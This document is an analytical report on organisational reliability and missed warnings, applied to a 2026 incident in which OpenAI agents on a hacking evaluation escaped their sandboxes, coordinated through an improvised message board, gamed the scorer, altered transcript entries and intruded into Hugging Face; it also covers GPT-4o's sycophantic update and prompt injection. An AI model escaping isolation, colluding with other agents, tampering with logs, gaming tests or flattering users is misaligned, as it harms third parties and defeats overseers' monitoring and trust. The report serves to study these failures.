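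In *Implementation of a high-reliability organization framework in a large integrated health care*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and Essen (2024) compared the first 18 facilities of the US veterans' health service to adopt the programme with 121 others. Most of these studies lack such a comparison. Morales and colleagues report that staff in the 18 facilities gave better ratings for teamwork, fair treatment after errors and openness about errors, and that these facilities reported more safety events. Recorded adverse events rose slightly in the 18 facilities and fell in the others. Serious safety events did not differ significantly between the groups.

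Sawyer and colleagues treated more reports as an improvement, while Vogus and Sutcliffe treated fewer reported errors as one. Either can be right, because a rise in reports may mean that staff notice more or that more is going wrong. An organisation that notices trouble sooner should report more small problems and have fewer serious ones. At one veterans' hospital, reports of non-serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients over three years, and potentially serious events fell from 104 to 42. This roughly fits the pattern, but reports of actually serious events did not change, and one hospital is too few to rule out other causes.

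### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

Charles Perrow thought that no set of practices could make a complex and tightly coupled system safe enough. His main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let out pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Backup pumps started, but two valves that someone had left closed blocked their water for the first eight minutes. A light on the control panel went off when the system sent the relief valve a signal to close, so the operators believed that it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, which they had been trained to fear, so they cut back the emergency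 cooling. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

Perrow argued that each failure was ordinary and that the operators' interpretation was reasonable given what they could see. He also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need people on the spot to think for themselves, but also need central control and instant obedience because there is no time for discussion. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

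The carriers are a partial counterexample to his argument. Each had a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues found that crews ran flight operations almost as equals, negotiating between units and appealing to rank only when they were stuck. People had learned when to switch between hierarchy and negotiation.

The accident at Three Mile Island may also have been foreseeable. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote memos asking the company to give operators clearer instructions, but no new instructions had reached Three Mile Island by the time of its accident in March 1979. In Turner's terms, the warning existed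 but did not reach the people who needed it. In a 2001 article, *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins drew on this history to argue that the accident had ordinary management causes.

That removes much of the support Perrow's best-known case gave him, though it does not refute him, since he expected pure "system accidents" to be rare. Working out the cause from the instruments was harder than it now appears, but the operators might have recognised it if someone had told them about Ohio, as an airline investigator would have tried to do. A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, and was not attached to the earlier diagnosis, finally had a second valve closed to stop the leak.

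### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion. That record seemed to strongly support the high-reliability view. The armed forces had money, discipline, constant training and several layers of backup. Sagan used declassified documents and interviews to find out what had happened in practice.

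Scott Sagan found a series of dangerous events that had stayed out of public view for decades. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring made it sound the order to launch. Pilots there started their nuclear-armed fighters down the runway before an officer drove out in front of them, flashing his lights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

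Sagan argued that backups can cause accidents because they make a system harder to understand. The alarm at Volk Field, for example, was part of a safeguard. He also argued that military commands had reasons to keep such events quiet or to present them as proof that the safeguards worked, which kept others from learning from them.

Somebody did stop the fighters, as a defender of the high-reliability view could point out, but that seems to have depended more on one officer being quick enough than on a dependable safeguard. Sagan's evidence therefore shows that a clean accident record can hide much more frequent trouble than outsiders suppose. It is weaker evidence of how often the same organisation caught trouble early, since those catches would have left even fewer traces. The undocumented corrections to the arresting gear leave the same gap in the evidence, though the missing records there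 may be of successes.

### Who counts as highly reliable

Hopkins raised a more basic difficulty in *The Problem of Defining High Reliability Organisations* (2007). Roberts had proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Almost any hazardous business can pass this test. A refinery that could explode in any hour would reach tens of thousands of safe hours within a few years, and Texas City would have passed comfortably before its 2005 explosion. A better test would compare accident rates among similar organisations, but the Berkeley team had not chosen its cases that way. Hopkins preferred to treat the five practices as an ideal for judging an organisation, whatever its record.

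Choosing organisations for their success has the same flaw as choosing them for their disasters. Having a dozen people listen to the arresting gear would not explain a carrier's success if badly run carriers did the same. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, also points out that the original studies looked at parts of larger organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. Enterprise had an excellent record for landing aircraft, but it ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise might have been partly responsible. The navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and Roberts thought it would benefit from a similar freedom to call a halt.

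High reliability may not last. APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, discusses the American submarine Greeneville, which surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship in 2001 and killed nine people. The sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commander, though their jobs required it. The article concludes that the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. This may be true, but if researchers withdraw the high-reliability label whenever an accident happens, no accident can count against the theory.

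In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues objected to the word "reliability", arguing that a system can be reliable and unsafe at once. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software probably treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early, although every part had worked as its designers intended. People watching for departures from the correct routine will not catch this kind of error, because the fault is in the routine.

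They also denied that the Berkeley cases tested Perrow's theory. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors, which leaves time to contain a problem in one place before it spreads. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues had similarly described the controllers' five-mile spacing as a deliberate margin for error. If designers have already removed the tight coupling, a good record shows the value of that design at least as much as that of attentive staff.

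### What the practices depend on

The organisations in the original studies had several advantages. Their technology changed slowly enough for crews to learn it. The Navy had gone from propeller aircraft to jets over many years, and it adopted a new method only after some unit had shown that it worked at sea. Everyone spent a very large share of their time training. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by only two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. The organisations also paid for spare capacity, because a unit can take over another's work only if it normally runs below its limit. The public was willing to pay for all this because a crash or a long blackout was unacceptable. The carriers were also training in peacetime, when a captain can usually stop flying for an hour without losing anything important. Rochlin and colleagues expected crews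 to accept more risk in war.

Stable staffing was not essential. The carriers managed without it, although the Navy's long-serving chiefs made up for some of the turnover. Some practices also don't need a large budget. Protecting someone who stops work by mistake requires little beyond accepting the lost time, and an investigator can ask why a week was quiet or telephone a specialist without new equipment. Macrae estimated that a team of four or five could handle the reports of a large airline. These habits seem the most likely to last in other organisations, but the evidence for them comes from observation, and no one has tested them separately.

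Even habits that take little effort need some spare time. In the hospital survey, units with more patients per nurse scored lower on the five practices, perhaps because nurses had less time to talk. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing*, a 2018 critique, argues that research in this field simplifies the processes that undermine its own recommendations. A plausible example of such a process is a manager telling staff to speak up while cutting the time they have to do so.

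Some high-reliability practices are harder to follow when the technology is new. Deference to expertise depends on somebody understanding the problem. When equipment is only a few years old, investigators also have few past errors or accidents to compare with an odd event, so they have to rely more on discrepancies and on things nobody has seen before. These are hard to recognise when people do not yet agree on how the system normally behaves.

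## What early signs did AI developers have before their failures?

AI developers face this difficulty with every new model, because it may behave in ways that no earlier model did. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to. About six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and two weeks before it, on-call staff had investigated an alert about the agents.

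On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, in which it acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Most of what outsiders know about decisions by OpenAI's staff comes from this report, so they are relying largely on the company's own account.

### The evaluation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents misused this service to leave messages for one another and to get online.

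Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task may look for another way to get a passing score, which researchers call reward hacking. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

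### The first signs, in May

The earliest stray file that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from 20 April. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. On 13 May other agents began finding such notes and writing their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board.

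Also on 13 May, an agent searched for the missing file on Hugging Face, using a user's access details that were already public. This activity may have gone further than OpenAI described in August. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found evidence that agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the activity looked like an attempt to find a way in, but saw no sign that it had worked. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about Wiedermann-Moeller's findings.

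Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed any of this when it happened. By 26 May, agents had got onto the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as unauthorised internet access. This is the first time, on the public record, that anyone at the company noticed such activity.

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were getting online, although Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, attributed this knowledge to OpenAI as a whole. In its report, OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told or what it decided. The route stayed open, and agents used the package service to reach an outside website on 4 June and were exchanging messages through it on 17 June.

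### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

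The responders had therefore quickly identified the right evaluation and the right service, and they knew that agents which were supposed to be isolated were in contact. They apparently did not discover that the agents had administrator control, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of that only on 5 July.

It is unclear why the on-call staff let the run continue. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought that scanning a network was ordinary behaviour for agents taking a hacking test, in which case they needed a better idea of what the agents were supposed to be doing. Or they may have been worried but believed that the sandbox would hold, in which case they needed to check it.

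### The outage and the restart

The agents kept using the package service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised changes to the settings and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They opened a security incident, and OpenAI took the service offline that day, preserved its stored data and revoked the agents' credentials.

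Over the next day OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the vulnerable parts and restricted what agents could ask it to do. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI had addressed the software flaw but not the agents' behaviour. The report states that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

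The repairs held briefly, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through another flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board and the internet access were available. It believes that this training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels, which repairing the package service could not undo.

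### The intrusion, and how OpenAI learned of it

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. By 13 July the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

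Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12.03 p.m. UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5.37 p.m. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of some of OpenAI's cloud systems.

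The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. That investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

### What the outside investigators could confirm

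Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

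Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. The attack began less than three days later, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions to the evaluation. METR's researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there was no sign of hostility towards Hugging Face for anyone to notice.

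The investigation confirms much of what the agents did in July but very little of what staff knew beforehand. OpenAI limited its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the May sightings, the safeguards or the company's response.

According to the METR report, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May, the information was much more widespread than OpenAI's report suggests. But they may have learned it from the company's review after July, in which case their account doesn't show what anyone missed at the time. METR also notes that other companies' agents have set up such boards.

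The records are less reliable because agents had experimented with making one command look like another in the transcripts of their work. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. But METR found clear evidence of altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the logs and the transcripts are different records. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, so they probably do not change the overall account.

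The researchers also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Where each warning failed

The four-way classification of failed warnings can be applied to each sign separately.

| Date | Sign | Who had it | What they did | Where the warning failed |
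|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents tried to get online, left notes for one another and used another person's access to Hugging Face | Apparently nobody, though OpenAI's systems recorded it | Nothing | Unknown |
| Around 26 May | An agent used the message board, and agents got online without permission | An internal team | Not recorded; the route stayed open | Probably not passed upward |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the network and used the package service to communicate | Responders and on-call staff | Advised that the run could continue | Noted but not appreciated; probably not passed upward |
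| 5 July | Agents had taken over the package service | Incident responders | Repaired the service; evaluations resumed two days later | Not put together |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI and the public | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected | Not put together |

The first row is a borderline case because it is debatable whether these signs were available to OpenAI at the time. OpenAI already used software to read the reasoning of its staff's coding agents, but had focused less on research runs. It could have used the same method to look for signs in May. When it searched its training records after July, it found that agents had tried to probe their surroundings increasingly often during one of the runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind had risen sharply.

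Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a good score. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the agent was getting better at programming.

The 26 May sighting could instead be classed as a warning that reached the right person but was misjudged, if the team reported what it had seen and a manager decided that it did not matter. "Not passed upward" fits better only because leaders still did not know in July that the message board was significant.

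By 5 July, OpenAI had most of the important evidence. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, responders had identified the message board in June, and now others had found that agents controlled the package service. Together, these findings showed that agents repeatedly worked around limits and shared what they learned, which was a reason to expect them to try again on the rebuilt service. But each finding on its own could be mistaken for a technical fault with a technical remedy.

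The event in the last row came too late to warn of the intrusion, which had already ended. But ExploitGym was still running, and the agents did not gain control of OpenAI's own cloud systems until 19 July. If OpenAI had remembered its agents' interest in Hugging Face, it might have searched its own records on 17 July, which would have left two days to stop the runs.

In its report, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. All three had already occurred together in the May training runs, although the scale and success of the July attack were new.

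### The employees' warnings

On 29 September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about the monitoring of the company's models. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü summarised the e-mails that the Times reviewed in *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*. The employees wrote that the company was not properly supervising its newest models during tests of their abilities and safety. Executives reportedly told staff to run the tests as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that the company had not adopted additional safety protocols despite their warning.

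E-mails are better evidence than later recollections, and these went to people with the authority to act. OpenAI's own report supports part of the warning, acknowledging that monitoring had focused more on internal coding work than on research runs. But the warning was general. An executive who believed it would have had reason to improve monitoring, but would not have known that agents were exchanging messages or that Hugging Face was at risk.

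How to classify this warning depends on what the executives thought. If they considered the risk small, they noted the warning but did not appreciate it. If they agreed that monitoring was poor but decided that the release date mattered more, the case falls outside the four classes, as the Barings case might. An instruction to work quickly fits either explanation.

Other warnings concerned the theft of company secrets. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, relies on accounts from five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had been telling senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could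 see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that recent actions showed its security programme was working. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

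It would be a mistake to count these complaints as early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion, because they were about people getting into OpenAI's systems, and the July incident involved OpenAI's own agents leaving them. Both sets of warnings concerned weak internal controls, but almost any large company has employees who think its controls are weak. Reuters' sources spoke after federal agents had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, so hindsight may explain why several former employees said the discovery had not surprised them.

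### How clear the signs were at the time

After the report came out, some accounts described the warning signs as clearer than OpenAI had. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Straits Times reported OpenAI as saying that early signals *should* have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI had written "could", conceding that an earlier response was possible but not that staff were wrong not to make one.

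Sydney Von Arx, of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, called the May probing of Hugging Face a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent the July breach. She made this judgement after the breach. In May, the activity was a small number of odd requests in the records of a very large computing operation, and it had done no known damage. Anyone who noticed the requests would have had good reason to ask why an agent in a training run was using a stranger's account, but not enough evidence to predict that hundreds of agents would attack the company.

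The 27 June alert is a stronger case because it came before the failure and reached people who could recommend stopping the run. The May team had independently seen the same message-board behaviour a month earlier. Stopping also seems to have been practical, because OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations for about two days the following week when it rebuilt the package service.

But stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, and they used a flaw that nobody had yet found. Continuing to investigate on 27 June would have been more valuable. Staff might then have discovered the agents' administrator control a week earlier, and leaders might have learned about the message board before they allowed the evaluations to resume.

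OpenAI's report does not give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. The monitoring tool may have raised many of these, because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack software.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over the incident. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of these cases public.

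These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, and the figure could support either side. Any cases after July came too late to serve as warnings of the intrusion. If most of the 80 cases came before July, staff had ample reason to expect agents to escape their limits again. But if nearly all of them ended without harm, each was weak evidence that a serious breach was about to happen.

OpenAI ran the agents' records through the monitoring system it expanded after the incident, which gives another way to judge whether the signs were detectable. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The records therefore contained enough information to raise an alarm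 in time. The result is weaker evidence of what people could have recognised in July, because OpenAI's staff knew what had happened when they improved the system. An alarm also does not determine what people do next, as the on-call staff's advice on 27 June shows.

### How long the events went unnoticed

The delays varied a great deal between events, and the date when someone at OpenAI noticed was often well before the public heard.

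| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used other people's access to search and probe Hugging Face | 13 May | Apparently after the July intrusion | The search on 26 August; the probing later, through an outside researcher |
| Exchanged messages and got online without permission | 12–26 May | Around 26 May, by one team | By August |
| Took over the package service | 26 June | 5 July | By August |
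| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Gained control of some of OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | The same day | By August |

OpenAI discovered the takeover of the package service after the service broke down, and the Hugging Face intrusion after an alarm about its own systems. Each discovery came after a nine-day delay, and neither came from a review of the agents' behaviour. The first might have come later if the agents had put less load on the service, and the second if they had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July.

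OpenAI detected a later incident much faster. In September 2026, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence for the new monitoring than the replay was, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. But it is a single case, and the company's account would not include incidents that the monitoring missed.

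The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. Researchers have linked the company's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a post-mortem in early May.

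Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, so there was no score to support the testers' impression. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

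The testers' unease belongs in the second class because the people deciding on the release knew about it and gave it too little weight. It was also a fairly weak sign, since the testers had noticed a change in tone and style but had not specifically identified sycophancy. Such a vague impression is easy to find in the record once the problem is known, and expert testers may have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble.

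However, the favourable measurements were weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model may score well in a trial that measures whether users like it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial and the training were therefore both biased towards pleasing the user. The testers were using different evidence, and a few more conversations to find out what bothered them would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing the update.

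## Do the same mechanisms explain what happened at AI developers?

Similarities between the GPT-4o release and Challenger are weak evidence that AI developers are repeating an old pattern, because anyone who searches a large company's records for schedule pressure, lost messages and misplaced confidence will find some. A better test is to work out what each mechanism would have left in the records, and then look for it.

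### The argument that AI developers are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which they believe is the first sustained attempt to do so. Their argument has four steps.

1. Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX share four mechanisms. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like delay, until people who urge caution have to prove that there is danger. *False assurance from prior success* treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. *Structural secrecy* keeps information from the people who decide. *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs as regulators grow closer to the companies they regulate.
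2. These mechanisms come from the way organisations manage risk under competition, so they need neither a particular technology nor bad intentions. A review of 33 studies found them in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.
3. AI developers show all four. They compete with one another while the United States competes with China. They take good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Their safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives. They also write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw.
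4. AI has no mature standard to measure against, so whatever companies usually do becomes the standard.

They conclude that AI developers may be predisposed to drift towards failure, and that a company could complete every one of its safety processes and still fail.

The first step has the selection problem common to accident research. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were good, and they concede that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. The third step needs evidence from inside AI companies, but the paper offers little. To show that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, it cites a 2014 book on superintelligence, a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of such races and a 2025 paper on cooperation between laboratories. The first three came out before ChatGPT existed, so they contain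 no evidence about who bore the burden of proof before a recent release. The word "erosion" also fits poorly, because oversight was never strong.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge their paper's main weakness, which is that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest that other researchers code successive versions of each company's policies. If the changes follow new safety information, the company is learning, but if they follow competitors' moves and the wording grows more permissive, normalisation is the better explanation.

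Barkett and colleagues admit two further problems with their paper. It treats companies and states alike, although their incentives differ. AI developers also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and some even make commentary on safety part of their commercial identity. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent drift if the organisation's structure stays the same, but they acknowledge that this is hard to verify.

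### Safety as a property of the whole system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry from safety science in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases.) They argue that safety is a property of a whole system of models, people, incentives and procedures, so no score for the model alone can establish it. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their chosen measure was hiding it.

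Part of the July incident fits this account well. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials for fetching software packages, and the agents used those credentials to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. Someone testing the package service alone would have found it working as designed.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is less novel than many people assume. They say the risks behind disasters such as Bhopal and Challenger were well known beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept anyone from acting. This second claim is too strong for several of these cases, in which people had the information but sincerely misjudged it. They also attribute the disasters more to priorities than to failures of sensemaking, and the two problems need different remedies.

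The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in December 2025, about companies that let AI models take actions on their behalf. Willison quotes its central passages in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. A model's output is never fully reliable, and an attacker can make it worse by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will read (prompt injection). Companies still let this output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger writes that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

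Rehberger's point is stronger than the equivalent one about the shuttle. Twenty-four safe flights could set an upper limit on the estimated risk, provided the next flight was like the others. An attacker chooses the conditions, so even thousands of safe uses may reveal little about the first serious attack. But Rehberger describes a general tendency. Evidence of normalisation would have to include records of particular companies dropping checks because earlier uses had gone well.

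### Commitment

If commitment explained the July incident, the record should show somebody taking a public position that was hard to reverse, then explaining away the evidence against it. The obvious candidate is the on-call staff's advice on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, but that advice was internal and anyone could have reversed it the next day. When responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over the package service, they took the service offline within the day. People defending an earlier judgement would have been more likely to argue that the new evidence was minor. OpenAI also began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within three days of completing its release, even though the release was a highly public decision.

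The one possible sign of commitment comes from after the event. A heading in OpenAI's August report describes evaluations like ExploitGym as "conducted in a secure environment", which resembles Kaluza calling the Macondo test results "rock solid" a week after the blowout. However, the same report explains at length how that environment failed, so the heading probably reflects careful drafting more than a belief anyone still held.

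The test is weak because OpenAI has published almost nothing about what its staff were thinking. The on-call staff may have been privately more committed to their first judgement than the timeline suggests.

### Routines and missing categories

The explanation from routine predicts something more specific. It predicts that staff will sort a new kind of event into an existing category, pass it to whoever handles that category, and close it once the usual question for that category is answered. They will then not notice any aspect of the event that the category leaves out.

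That is roughly what happened. On 27 June staff treated the event as a cybersecurity alert and decided that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July much the same behaviour was treated first as an outage and then as a security incident, so responders asked how to secure the service and blocked the flaw they had found. Both questions were handled competently, but nobody seems to have had the job of asking why agents kept looking for ways round their limits, or whether they would do it again on the rebuilt service. NASA's orbiter managers had closed the 1983 foam anomaly in the same way, by repairing the tiles.

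OpenAI's own diagnosis is close to this. The company acknowledges that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". In August it was writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which one team had seen in May and responders had seen in June. OpenAI was also deciding which teams must take part and who can order a pause. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

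The company now also expects staff who receive a severe alert about a model's behaviour to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue the evaluation unless someone found a reason to stop it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the missing-category explanation. First, OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and the new rules are an addition to it. A suitable category therefore existed, at least on paper, but nothing would have moved a security alert into it. Second, a missing category is a convenient finding for a company in legal trouble, because it implies that no one was at fault and the remedy is a new procedure. The explanation would be more convincing if it came from the responders' own notes.

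The GPT-4o update gives this explanation some independent support. It involved a different team and a different kind of failure, more than a year earlier, and again the testers' concerns had little influence because no release check covered them.

### Normalisation

Evidence of normalisation would have to cover a longer period and show that people knew about departures, decided to accept them, and judged later departures by comparison with the earlier ones.

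The message boards are not a case of people getting used to a warning sign, because nobody appears to have noticed the first notes. The first sighting came only about a month before the June alert, and nothing shows that the people who handled the alert knew about the sighting.

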